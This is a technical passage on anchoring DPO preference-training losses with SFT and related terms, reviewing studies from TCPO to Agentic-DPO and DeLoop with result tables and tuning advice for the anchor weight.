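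The weight gives less influence to reasoning that does not lead reliably to its action. Unlike the rest of the loss, the L2 term compares the probability of one action with a fixed target, so an equal fall in the probability of the rejected output cannot cancel a fall in the probability of that action. If a piece of reasoning led to the right command with probability 0.98 in the reference model and now does so with probability 0.60, the penalty is $0.38\kappa$.

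Jiao and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model and at least five random seeds. The table shows average success in ALFWorld. Their main baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning method.

| Training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only (figure from earlier work) | 17.7 |
| DPO | 18.8 |
| PPO | 20.0 |
| TCPO, weighting only | 23.0 |
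| TCPO, L2 term only | 23.1 |
| TCPO, weighting and L2 term in sequence | 24.5 |
| TCPO, both together | 26.7 |

TCPO beat PPO on all six types of task, though only by 5.9% to 5.6% on cooling tasks. The weighting and the L2 term each improved on DPO by just over four points, and they worked best together. The benefit was less consistent in four card-based tasks, where TCPO averaged 42.9% and the paper gives two different figures for PPO, 42.7% and 32.8%. On one of the four, moving a number towards a target, TCPO scored 70.0% and PPO 89.4%.

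Success in ALFWorld varied widely with the strength of the anchor. It was 13.3% with $\kappa=0.001$, 20.8% with 0.01, 26.7% with 0.1 and 18.8% with 1. A weak anchor may let the link between reasoning and action decay, while a strong one may prevent useful learning. But the lowest setting almost removes the L2 term, so its result should have been close to the 23.0% for weighting alone. The ten-point gap suggests that results vary considerably between experiments, and the tables include no measure of that variation. Jiao and colleagues also measured success during training instead of on a separate set of tasks. The ablations support the L2 term, but the size of its benefit is uncertain.

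They also tried a KL penalty on the same step, but it converged less well. The L2 term has steadier gradients, but it does little to stop an already improbable action from becoming even less probable. A fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 barely increases the L2 term, but it can add much more to a KL penalty.

Jiao and colleagues recorded the probabilities of action tokens over the first 2,000 training steps, which most work on embodied agents does not do. Almost all were close to 1 with the weighting, but with ordinary DPO they were widely spread and some were below 0.9. Ordinary DPO therefore made the planner's choice of action less certain after it had written its reasoning. These probabilities do not directly measure displacement, because the contexts changed as the agent learned and the recorded actions were not only preferred ones.

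The L2 term also doesn't anchor the absolute probability of the reasoning itself. If the planner becomes half as likely to write that the fan is running and needs to be off, the penalty stays at zero as long as that reasoning, when it appears, still leads to the command to turn the fan off.

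## Adding a term that holds up the preferred output's probability

Unlike TCPO's L2 term, some changes to the DPO loss protect the probability of the whole preferred output. Some of them push that probability up harder, while others push the rejected output's probability down less.

### Adding the SFT loss

The simplest of these anchors adds the SFT loss on the preferred output:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

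Liu and colleagues proposed adding an SFT term to the DPO loss in 2024 and called the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO). If the probabilities of both outputs fall by the same factor, the DPO loss stays the same but the SFT term rises. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the SFT term. Changing $\beta$ doesn't change the direction of the training step for a pair, but adding the SFT term does.

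In the model with a two-dimensional hidden state and three outputs, an SFT step on the preferred output moves the hidden state along (1.6, −0.4). This raises the preferred output's log-probability by 2.72 units, but it raises the rejected output's by 3.52, because the two output vectors share their first entry. SFT alone therefore shrinks the margin by 0.8. The table gives the changes in log-probability, in units of $\beta$, from combining SFT with DPO in a very small step at the start of training, where the DPO part has weight $\beta/2$.

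| λ | Preferred | Rejected | Other | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | −0.40 | −2.40 | +1.60 | +2.00 |
| 0.1β | −0.13 | −2.05 | +1.15 | +1.92 |
| 0.4β | +0.69 | −0.99 | −0.19 | +1.68 |
| β | +2.32 | +1.12 | −2.88 | +1.20 |
| 3β | +7.76 | +8.16 | −11.84 | −0.40 |

The preferred output's probability rises only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.147β. The rejected output's probability falls only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.68β, and the margin grows only if $\lambda$ is below 2.5β. At $\beta=0.1$, these limits are 0.015, 0.068 and 0.25. If $\lambda$ is below the first limit, the anchor slows displacement without stopping it. If $\lambda$ is above the second, the rejected output, which is the dangerous action in a safety pair, becomes more likely.

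The limits change during training. Once the model predicts a preference with 90% confidence, the weight of the DPO part has dropped from β/2 to β/10, so the same $\lambda$ has five times as much relative influence. The SFT gradient also grows as the preferred output becomes less probable. If plain DPO had already moved 98% of the probability to the third output, a $\lambda$ of 0.08β would be enough to make the preferred output's probability rise again. A weak SFT term may therefore let that probability fall early in training but stop the fall later.

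### Floors, thresholds and separate pushes

The other losses are easier to compare in terms of the two outputs' implicit rewards, $r^+$ and $r^-$. In this notation the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)$.

Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive penalises the preferred output only when its probability is below the reference model's:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r^+-r^--\lambda\max(0,-r^+)\big)$$

*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the term as a response to DPO's difficulty with pairs that differ by only a few edits. The penalty is zero at the start of training, so the first step is an ordinary DPO step. If that step lowers the preferred output's probability, the loss then pushes it back up $1+\lambda$ times as strongly. When $\lambda$ is 50, for example, even a tiny fall is strongly corrected, so the reference probability acts as a floor.

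A softer version comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, a method for models that read images. They add a reward threshold to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(r^+-\delta)$$

By default $\delta$ is zero, which again corresponds to the reference probability. The term's upward push on the preferred output's probability is at half strength when $r^+=\delta$ and fades gradually above that, so the term keeps raising outputs whose probability has never fallen.

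D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, drop the shared margin and treat the two rewards separately. They propose two losses:

$$\text{APO-zero:}\;\;-\sigma(r^+)+\sigma(r^-),\qquad \text{APO-down:}\;\;\sigma(r^+)-\sigma(r^+-r^-)$$

APO-zero, which Lee and colleagues tried on branch pairs, pushes the preferred output's probability up and the rejected output's down. APO-down should lower both, the rejected one further, and suits cases where the preferred outputs are worse than what the model already writes. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that APO-zero's gradients fade as either reward moves away from zero, up or down. A preferred output whose probability has already fallen a long way therefore gets little upward push. At $r^+=-5$, the push is about 1/38 of its initial strength, whereas the SFT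 gradient would have grown.

The same text-to-speech paper describes noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), which sets a target for the preferred output's reward instead of pushing it up without limit. If this reward is treated as an independent variable, its optimum is $\log 2$. At $\beta=0.1$, reaching that optimum requires a 1,024-fold rise in probability, which is modest for a long answer but impossible for an action that already has a probability of 0.3.

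### Weakening the push on the rejected output

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected reward by a constant $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma(r^+-f\,r^-)$$

They prove that, compared with a DPO step, this changes the preferred output's log-probability by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ and the margin by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\big(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\lVert g^-\rVert^2\big)$. The first expression was positive for 71% of test pairs from UltraFeedback, and the second was negative for 82%. The preferred output's probability is therefore usually higher than after a DPO step, and the margin is usually smaller.

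*ACPO* replaces the constant with a coefficient $\alpha$ that changes during training:

$$-\log\sigma(r^+-\alpha\,r^-),\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r^+-\tau}{r^-},\;0.3,\;0.95\right)$$

The optimiser treats $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The target $\tau$ is 0.1 for each token in the two outputs. While the margin is below the target and the rejected output has lost probability, $\alpha$ stays at 0.95 and the loss is nearly plain DPO. Once the margin passes the target, $\alpha$ shrinks and the loss pushes down the rejected output's probability less strongly.

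The paper describes the target as a factor of 1.1 in probability per token, but its rewards include $\beta=0.1$, so the formula requires a factor of about 2.7. If the rejected output has gained probability, $r^-$ is positive and $\alpha$ drops to 0.3 unless the preferred reward already exceeds the target. ACPO then pushes least on rejected outputs that have become more likely, although a dangerous action needs a stronger push when it has become more likely.

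### One update with two weights

Chen and colleagues show that these losses have more in common than their formulas suggest. Any loss that depends only on the two log-probabilities moves the parameters along

$$w^+g^+-w^-g^-$$

and the choice of loss affects only the two weights. Let $R=w^+/w^-$, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When $\rho$ is positive, the preferred output does not fall and the rejected one does not rise as long as

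$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert g^-\rVert}{\lVert g^+\rVert}\;\le\;R\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert g^-\rVert}{\lVert g^+\rVert}$$

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it, both outputs become less probable, and above it, both become more probable. In the three-vector example, the band runs from 1.29 to 2.36. It narrows as the gradients become more parallel, so for very similar outputs there may be almost no room between an anchor that is too weak and one that is too strong.

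The same calculation gives weights for each loss above. In the table, $s=\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the expression inside the main $\sigma$, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$.

| Loss | Weight on preferred | Weight on rejected | $R$ at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta s$ | $\beta s$ | 1 |
| DPO with SFT term | $\beta s+\lambda$ | $\beta s$ | $1+2\lambda/\beta$ |
| DPO-Positive | $\beta s$, or $(1+\lambda)\beta s$ below the reference | $\beta s$ | 1 |
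| DPO with reward threshold at 0 | $\beta s+\beta\sigma(-r^+)$ | $\beta s$ | 2 |
| APO-zero | $\beta\sigma'(r^+)$ | $\beta\sigma'(r^-)$ | 1 |
| DPO-Shift | $\beta s$ | $f\beta s$ | $1/f$ |
| ACPO | $\beta s$ | $\alpha\beta s$ | 1.05 to 3.33 |

DPO-Shift with $f=0.6$ and an SFT term with $\lambda=\beta/3$ both start at $R=1.67$, so their first steps point in the same direction. Later steps differ because the SFT term keeps its full weight after the model has learned the preference. In the example, DPO-Shift stops the preferred output's probability from falling only if $f$ is below 0.77.

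APO-zero starts by moving the model in exactly the same direction as DPO, so in the example the preferred output's probability falls at first. If the preferred reward stays near zero and $\beta=0.1$, the rejected output must become about 32,000 times less probable before $R$ reaches 1.29. For a 300-token answer, that is a 3% drop in probability per token, which training reaches quickly. For a ten-token command, the drop is a factor of 2.8 per token. APO-zero may therefore start protecting a short action much later than a long reply.

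Chen and colleagues also propose reward calibration, which rescales the two weights during training to keep $R$ at $\lVert g^-\rVert/\lVert g^+\rVert$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. It kept more runs in the band and added little time (11.4 hours instead of 11 for Mistral-7B). The benefit to the finished models is less clear. For Mistral-7B trained with DPO, calibration raised the average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4, but most of the other losses they tested averaged about 36 without it. The 24.3 is also suspect. That model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about chance, yet it solved as many grade-school maths problems as the models whose training hadn't failed. Three of its scores also match those of another failed run to two decimal places. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose DPO run hadn't failed, calibration raised the average from 44.8 to 45.3.

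### Whether a higher probability gives a better model

Early evidence for adding an anchor term to the loss came from Smaug-72B, which Pal and colleagues trained with DPO-Positive. In early 2024 it became the first open model to average over 80% on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard compares whole models, so this result is only weak evidence of how much the term contributed.

Yang and colleagues' experiments separate the probability from the quality of the answers. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch and measured its perplexity on preferred test answers, which is the reciprocal of the typical probability of a token. It was 19.0 with DPO and 4.5 with $f=0.95$, so the typical token was about four times as probable with the weaker push. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers out of ten, the same setting was slightly worse than DPO:

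| Llama-3-8B | SFT | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 | f = 0.9 | f = 0.95 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 5.64 | 6.12 | 6.73 | 6.74 | 6.44 | 6.51 |

A small $f$ weakens the comparison between the preferred and rejected outputs too much. The best values beat DPO by about 0.2 points, but Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, and the drop between $f=0.9$ and $f=0.95$ suggests that chance accounts for part of the differences. For Qwen2-7B, no constant $f$ beat DPO, although raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 did (7.04 against 6.88). In a separate test, a judge model favoured DPO-Shift when $f$ was near 1. Its judgement also depended on how close an answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a loss that keeps such answers probable. Values above 1 are dangerous, and at $f=1.05$ the model soon produced unreadable text.

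D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested when an anchor should raise the preferred output's probability. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs built from the same 32,000 prompts. The sets differed in who wrote the preferred answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is an average over checkpoints from 18 epochs.

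| Source of preferred answers | DPO | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models, mostly weaker | −0.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Better of two answers by the model itself | +0.6 | −0.9 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's edit of the model's answer | −1.7 | −0.9 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | −6.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | −12.5 |

Raising the probability of weaker models' answers did harm, while raising the probability of improved answers helped. For the first three rows, the same loss was best on a second version of the benchmark. In the last row, the ranking of the two APO losses reversed, so that comparison is unreliable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero for the model's own answers too, but they base this on the best checkpoint of each run. APO-down did better on average over training.

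The third row is relevant to branch pairs because an edited answer differs from the original only where it needs to. DPO made the model worse on these very similar pairs while APO-zero improved it, as one would expect if DPO had displaced probability. On held-out pairs, DPO's rewards started high, like APO-zero's, and then sank, like APO-down's. But this happened on all four datasets, so the similarity of the pairs cannot fully explain it.

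Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) combines an SFT term with a version of DPO that has no reference model. It carries the opposite risk, as Chen and colleagues found that it often exceeded the upper edge of the band and made both outputs more likely. In Yuan, Yu and colleagues' comparison, CPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 0.2 to 9.5 points below DPO's for all four starting models, and CPO scored below DPO in three of four comparisons on Arena-Hard. These results are only weak evidence against strong SFT terms, because the missing reference model could also explain them.

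### The comparison of 20 losses

Papers that propose a loss usually test it with their own data and settings. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) instead trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO and 19 variants on the same preference pairs, using five random seeds for each method and the published default settings for each variant. Li then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

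| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO (includes SFT) | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| CPO (includes SFT) | 51.4 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – | – |
| APO | 48.1 | −1.7 | 0.32 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 comparisons, one or two will often look significant by chance. Li therefore required a p-value below 0.0026, and no variant beat DPO by that standard. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that changes to the loss matter much less than model size or the general type of training.

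The result is a good reason to distrust a claimed gain of one or two points from a new loss function, but it doesn't show that anchors have no effect. With five seeds and this much variation, DPO-Positive would have needed a lead of five or six points to pass. A bug in the order of the training data also made the final loss value identical across all five seeds for 12 of the 20 loss functions, which is hard to reconcile with the reported spread in accuracy for every function. Li fixed the bug and reran five methods, none of which used an anchored loss.

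All three losses in the table that explicitly support the preferred output scored above DPO. The small model size may explain this better than displacement does, because plain SFT also beat DPO at this size in Li's corrected runs, 54.4% to 49.1%. With seven billion parameters, DPO beat SFT, 83.9% to 76.4%. Li did not run DPO-Positive at that size.

### Results for vision-language models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained two vision-language models on 10,000 pairs. On MMHalBench, which tests whether models describe things that are not in the image, DPO barely changed the three-billion-parameter model's rate of hallucinated answers (58% to 56%) and raised the seven-billion-parameter model's from 57% to 65%. With MDPO the rates were 42% and 54%, but the smaller model mentioned fewer of the objects that were there (67%, against 74% with DPO). MDPO adds both the reward threshold and pairs that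 contrast images, so the threshold alone may not account for the gain.

The comparison in *ACPO* comes closer to testing the anchor. It trained InternVL3 models, which had been through SFT but no preference training, on about 320,000 pairs. The 14-billion-parameter model's preferred reward ended at about +10 with ACPO, compared with +2 with DPO, and the margin was slightly larger with ACPO. The table gives scores on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are absent from an image.

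| Model | Before | DPO | DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 88.5 | 86.9 | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.8 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 89.3 |

ACPO undid the damage from DPO in both models, but it improved on the starting models by less than one point. For the larger model, a constant 5% reduction in the rejected reward worked nearly as well. The paper reports that ACPO's advantage over DPO on its main hallucination benchmarks is statistically significant, but the test resamples the questions and doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs. The training data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

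### What an SFT term leaves unprotected

An SFT term can keep the preferred outputs probable while the model gets worse at something else. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using 549 preference pairs and eight seeds. The loss added an SFT term to length-normalised DPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, with $\beta$ and $\lambda$ both 0.5. In about two-thirds of the pairs, a long analytical answer was preferred to a shorter one stripped of figures and dates. In the rest, the right software tool was preferred to a wrong one.

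The anchor worked as intended on the training pairs. The preferred outputs' average log-probability per token ended within 0.1 of its starting value, and the drop in the rejected outputs' log-probability accounted for over 96% of the margin. Yuan then tested three tasks with strict output formats.

| Task | Accuracy before (%) | After (%) | Change in correct answer's log-probability, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
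| Extract three fields from a filing | 97.5 | 97.0 | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8 | 95.2 | −1.04 |
| Choose one of five routing labels | 93.8 | 63.6 | −1.47 |

The model got much worse at routing, a task that resembles what a planner does. It had to reply with a short label from a fixed list, and no preference pair contained this task. Partway through training, almost 20% of its replies were not valid labels. Many were invented labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end, invalid labels had dropped to 11%, so testing only the final checkpoint would have missed the worst of the format errors. Valid but wrong labels, however, had risen to 26%.

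Missing coverage does not fully explain the losses, since the extraction task had no pairs either and was almost unharmed. This may be because its answers share company names and section titles with the training data. Greedy decoding again hid some of the loss on tool calls, where the correct answer's probability per token fell to about a third of its earlier value but accuracy dropped by only 3.5 points.

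Yuan ran no version without the SFT term, so it is unclear whether the term limited the damage, contributed to it or made no difference. By the end of training, $\beta$ times the margin was typically about 7, and for a pair with that value the SFT term's weight was over a thousand times that of the preference part. Monitoring margins also requires a fixed numerical format, because the average of $\beta$ times the margin was 7.1 in the 4-bit format Yuan used for training but 2.95 when the same trained weights ran on the uncompressed model.

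### Choosing a form and tuning λ

The choice of term should depend on the quality of the preferred outputs. If they are good enough to imitate, DPO with an SFT term is a sensible default. It is simple, and it raises an output's probability more strongly the less probable the output becomes. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, it stopped the preferred replies from becoming less probable, although filtering the pairs improved behaviour more. DPO-Positive suits preferred outputs that are acceptable but not worth promoting, because it resists a fall in their probability and otherwise leaves the DPO loss unchanged. If the model already writes better outputs than the preferred ones, adding any term that raises the preferred outputs' probability is a mistake, and better pairs will help more than a different loss.

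DPO-Shift is an alternative that takes little extra compute and suits chat data, where the rejected answer is often only slightly worse. It is less suitable for safety pairs because it reduces how strongly training discourages the dangerous action. SquaredPO also limits the fall in the preferred output's probability, but it does so by changing the divergence rather than adding a term.

For an SFT term, Chen and colleagues' midpoint gives a first guess:

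$$\lambda_0=\frac{\beta}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert g^-\rVert}{\lVert g^+\rVert}-1\right)$$

In the three-vector example this is 0.37β. A trainer can estimate the ratio on a few hundred pairs before training, using only the output layer's gradients, which gave nearly the same band as full gradients on Mistral-7B. If the ratio is below one, the preferred output's probability should not fall at first, and the run can start without an anchor.

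The effect of a published $\lambda$ depends on whether the code sums or averages token log-probabilities, so it is essential to check this before using the value. DPO normally sums them over an output. If the SFT term averages them instead, its effective strength is $\lambda$ divided by the output's length, so 0.5 becomes 0.0025 for a 200-token reply but 0.05, twenty times as strong, for a ten-token command.

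Short runs at $0$, $\lambda_0/3$, $\lambda_0$ and $3\lambda_0$ will usually show whether a setting is too small or too large. If the probability of the preferred outputs in held-out pairs falls faster than that of samples from the reference model, $\lambda$ is too small. If the probability of the rejected outputs rises, or the margin stops growing early, $\lambda$ is too large. The term's relative strength grows during training, so the curves need checking late in the run as well as at the start. If a large $\lambda$ looks best, a run with SFT alone on the same preferred outputs will show whether the comparisons contribute anything.

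The choice between settings that pass these checks should depend on sampled behaviour, because Yang and colleagues' results show that a much higher probability need not mean better answers. The tests should include tasks that no preference pair covers. If performance on those tasks drops while the probability of the preferred outputs holds steady, raising $\lambda$ only adds protection for outputs that were already stable, so the missing tasks need their own examples in the training data.

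## When a demonstration anchor helps an agent and when it hurts

An SFT term makes sense when the preferred outputs are good enough to imitate. Two experiments show how much this condition matters. In *Agentic-DPO* (July 2026), Yixiong Chen and Alan Yuille found that an agent performed worse after preference training without an SFT term than after imitation alone. In *DeLoop* (October 2026), Chen, Singh and colleagues reported that adding an SFT term restored much of the behaviour DPO had removed.

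### Expert actions against the model's own mistakes

Chen and Yuille's method builds branch pairs from recorded expert trajectories, without running the environment:

1. SFT on the expert trajectories produces the starting model, which also serves as the reference model.
2. In a context from an expert trajectory, the current model proposes four actions. The program discards any it cannot parse and any that express the expert's decision in other words, such as the same tool call with its arguments reordered.
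3. The most probable remaining action becomes the rejected output, and the expert's action becomes the preferred one. If nothing remains, the program skips that context.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO plus an SFT term on the expert's action.
5. The updated model then supplies new mistakes in other expert contexts. Training runs for five such rounds.

The method also shows the model each decision in several formats, which Chen and Yuille call policy-preserving augmentation. A tool named `find_user_id_by_name_zip` may become `lookup_customer_by_name_zip`, and the list of available tools changes to match. Both actions in a pair always use the same format, so the model cannot tell them apart by format alone. Another variation adds an earlier mistake and its correction to the history without changing the correct next action.

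The table gives accuracy in per cent on StableToolBench, averaged over three seeds. StableToolBench tests whether a model calls the right tool. The "altered" tasks rename tools, add irrelevant ones or change the prompt in other ways that leave the right decision unchanged.

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B: original | Altered | Gemma3-4B: original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 52.3 | 65.4 | 50.1 |
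| SFT with augmentation | 83.4 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 70.1 |
| Full method | 90.9 | 85.5 | 76.5 | 72.8 |
| Full method without augmentation | 88.0 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 64.0 |
| Full method without SFT term | 72.5 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 58.1 |
| Full method without warm-up | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The run without the SFT term started from the model in the second row, so preference training alone lowered Qwen's score by 10.9 points and Gemma's by 9.9. Gemma's final score was lower than with plain SFT. With the SFT term, the same kind of training raised their scores by 7.5 and 4.1 points, respectively. The standard deviation between seeds was under five points in all these runs, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

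Displacement would produce this pattern, and Chen and Yuille say that the SFT term keeps the expert action's probability from falling. But the paper and its appendix report no log-probabilities. The comparison also puts plain DPO at a disadvantage. The method sets $\beta$ to 0.008 and divides it by the square root of the action's length, which gives 0.0016 for a 25-token action. At that value, 90% confidence requires a margin of about 1,370, so the preference updates hardly weaken during training. Plain DPO with a larger $\beta$ might have done less damage.

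The full method includes a warm-up, and the result of the one test that omits it is harder to explain. Chen and Yuille report that the parser rejected every output because the model had drifted from the required format before preferences could have any effect. But the untrained Qwen model scored 45.2%, so it could already write valid actions. If none of its proposals had parsed, the program would have formed no pairs and left the model unchanged. Some of the training must therefore have made the model stop following the format, and the SFT term did not prevent this.

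### How much of the update comes from preferences

Chen and Yuille's Proposition 1 compares the two parts of the loss at the start of preference training. It treats every action as having its own adjustable score. For one pair, a DPO step raises the expert action's score and lowers the rejected action's score, each with weight $\beta/2$. If the rejected actions are random samples from the reference model, the average gradients with respect to the scores are

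$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-q),\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}-q$$

where $q$ is the expert's distribution over actions. Both point the same way, so the SFT term reinforces the preference term instead of opposing it.

The proposition cannot explain why training failed without the SFT term, because it leaves out the links between scores that cause displacement.

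With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta=0.008$, the demonstration term has a weight of 0.5 and the preference term a weight of 0.004, so preferences supply less than 1% of the initial update. Dividing $\beta$ by the square root of the length reduces that share further.

The SFT term becomes weaker relative to the preference term as the model learns. Suppose the expert's action has probability $p$ and a single mistake has the rest. The SFT term then changes the two scores with weight $\lambda(1-p)$, and the preference term with weight $\beta/2$. The preference weight stays at 0.004, while the SFT weight falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$ to 0.05 at $p=0.9$ and reaches 0.004 only at $p=0.992$. But at that point only about 3% of sets of four samples contain a mistake, so few pairs come from such contexts.

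The method's lead over augmented SFT could also come largely from extra imitation of difficult steps. The program skips contexts where it finds no mistake, so the SFT term trains only on decisions the model has just got wrong. Running the same procedure with $\beta$ set to zero would test this, but the paper has no such run.

The gains are large, whatever their cause. On the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer over many turns, a nine-billion-parameter model completed 23.8% of tasks after augmented SFT and 41.4% with the full method. On Mind2Web, which tests actions on web pages, its accuracy per step rose from 52.4% to 64.4%.

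### Training an agent to stop repeating itself

Chen, Singh and colleagues count a loop whenever an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result. On CodeGym, a set of programming problems that agents solve through tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history and in 57.3% when a summary replaced the older steps.

Their method, DeLoop, makes preference pairs from these runs. It uses the repeated call as the rejected output and the agent's first later action that is neither a loop nor the same call as the preferred output. It pairs both with the history just before the repeat. In one run, the agent kept searching for an unvisited server and finding the same one until it marked that server as visited. In the resulting pair, marking the server is the preferred output and searching again is the rejected one.

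DeLoop uses neither an expert nor success labels, and 82.6% of its 8,000 pairs come from runs that failed the task. The preferred action comes from later in the run, so it may not be the best action in the earlier context. DeLoop assumes only that this action is better than repeating a call whose answer the agent already has.

The next table gives results on 300 test tasks with summarised histories. DPO used $\beta=0.05$ and started from the untrained model, with no warm-up.

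| Training on the same 8,000 pairs | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| DPO | 6.1 | 25.9 |
| DPO with SFT term | 27.0 | 21.3 |
| SFT on preferred actions | 37.7 | 21.3 |

The SFT term also raised the average number of steps per task from 4.67 to 7.90, though the untrained model took 15.00. It increased looping on two other datasets, from 19.0% to 42.1% on one that included household tasks and from 34.7% to 37.3% on pairs ranked by task outcome. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested only one weight for the term, so a smaller one might have done less harm.

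### Why the SFT term brought loops back

Chen, Singh and colleagues explain the result through the gradient. Their SFT term has weight 1 and averages log-probabilities over the tokens of the preferred output, so for a 40-token action it adds 1/40, or 0.025, to that output's weight in the gradient. The DPO term starts with the same weight, $\beta/2=0.025$. The SFT term therefore doubles the initial push towards the preferred action and leaves the push against the loop unchanged. As the margin grows, the DPO weight shrinks and the SFT term makes up more of the update.

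If the gradients of the two actions overlap, the SFT term also raises the looping action's probability, and the training logs show that this happened. The table gives average log-probabilities at the start and end of two runs that differ only in the SFT term.

| Training | Preferred action | Looping action | β × margin at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −44.0 to −51.1 | −40.6 to −132.6 | 4.25 |
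| DPO with SFT term | −43.6 to −3.1 | −40.4 to −28.7 | 1.44 |

The plain DPO run nearly eliminated loops, even though it made the preferred action about 1,200 times less probable, a drop that Razin and colleagues define as likelihood displacement. The SFT term prevented displacement but made the looping action about 120,000 times more probable than before training. As in the refusal experiment, someone choosing a model by the preferred output's probability alone would have chosen the wrong one.

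The starting values are puzzling, because an agent that always takes its most probable token should not assign its own actions log-probabilities near −40. In a separate test at 250 loops outside the training data, the untrained model gave both actions log-probabilities of around −3.4. The training text may have had a different format from the agent's usual output. If so, much of the rise in both probabilities reflects the model learning that format. On the separate test, a DPO model that had also trained on household pairs still lowered both log-probabilities, but by far less, about 0.6 for the preferred action and 1.7 for the looping action.

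### Where the lost probability went

At the same 250 points, Chen, Singh and colleagues recorded the single action each model would take. DPO cut the share of looping actions from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the share that matched the recorded recovery hardly changed (20.8% before, 19.2% after). Calls to `Done()`, which ends the task with an answer, rose the most, from 3.6% to 24.0%. Malformed actions rose slightly, from 14.8% to 17.6%.

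Some pairs list `Done()` as the preferred action, so displacement does not explain the whole increase. But a model trained by reinforcement learning that only penalised loops, with no preferred actions, chose `Done()` 26.0% of the time. Discouraging one action seems enough to make this agent finish early.

With the chosen settings, finishing early did little harm. On the 164 tasks where the DPO model answered within four steps on average, it solved 30.1% of runs in 2.7 steps, while the untrained model solved the same share in 13.0 steps. In steps five to nine of the runs that got that far, the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1%, so shorter runs were not the only reason loops became rarer.

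With stronger training, the agent went from finishing early to giving up. Raising the learning rate almost fourfold cut the loop rate to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps on average and completed 19.3% of tasks. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 reduced completion to 16.3%. Selecting a model by loop rate alone would have favoured the higher learning rate over the setting that worked best.

The preferred action still mattered even though its probability fell. When Chen, Singh and colleagues trained on the original pairs, 5.7% of runs looped. This rose to 41.9% when they replaced the preferred action with a random action from the same history, and to 36.1% when they replaced it with a preferred action from another pair. A sensible preferred action makes the comparison more useful, even if the model never learns to copy it.

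### The order of SFT and DPO

A separate SFT stage can also undo the effects of DPO. In a smaller test, 6.5% of runs looped after DPO. SFT on the agent's own successful runs then raised the looping rate to 29.7%, and another stage of DPO lowered it to 2.3%. Task completion fell from 16.4% to 12.5% after SFT, then rose to 21.1% after the further DPO. These completion rates are consistent with a set of 128 tasks, in which case the changes amount to 5 and 11 tasks.

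Chen, Singh and colleagues conclude that DPO should come last. They did not test SFT followed by a single stage of DPO, the order that Chen and Yuille use, so their result is not evidence against an SFT warm-up.

### What separates the two cases

| | Agentic-DPO | DeLoop |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred action | The expert's, in the same context | The agent's own, from later in the run |
| Its quality | The dataset's correct answer | Unchecked, usually from a failed run |
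| Aim | Teach the right action | Suppress a repeated one |
| Warm-up | SFT on expert trajectories | None |
| β | 0.008, divided by the square root of length | 0.05 |
| Weight of SFT term | 0.5 | 1, averaged over tokens |
| Effect of SFT term | Accuracy rises from 72.5% to 90.9% | Loops rise from 6.1% to 27.0% |

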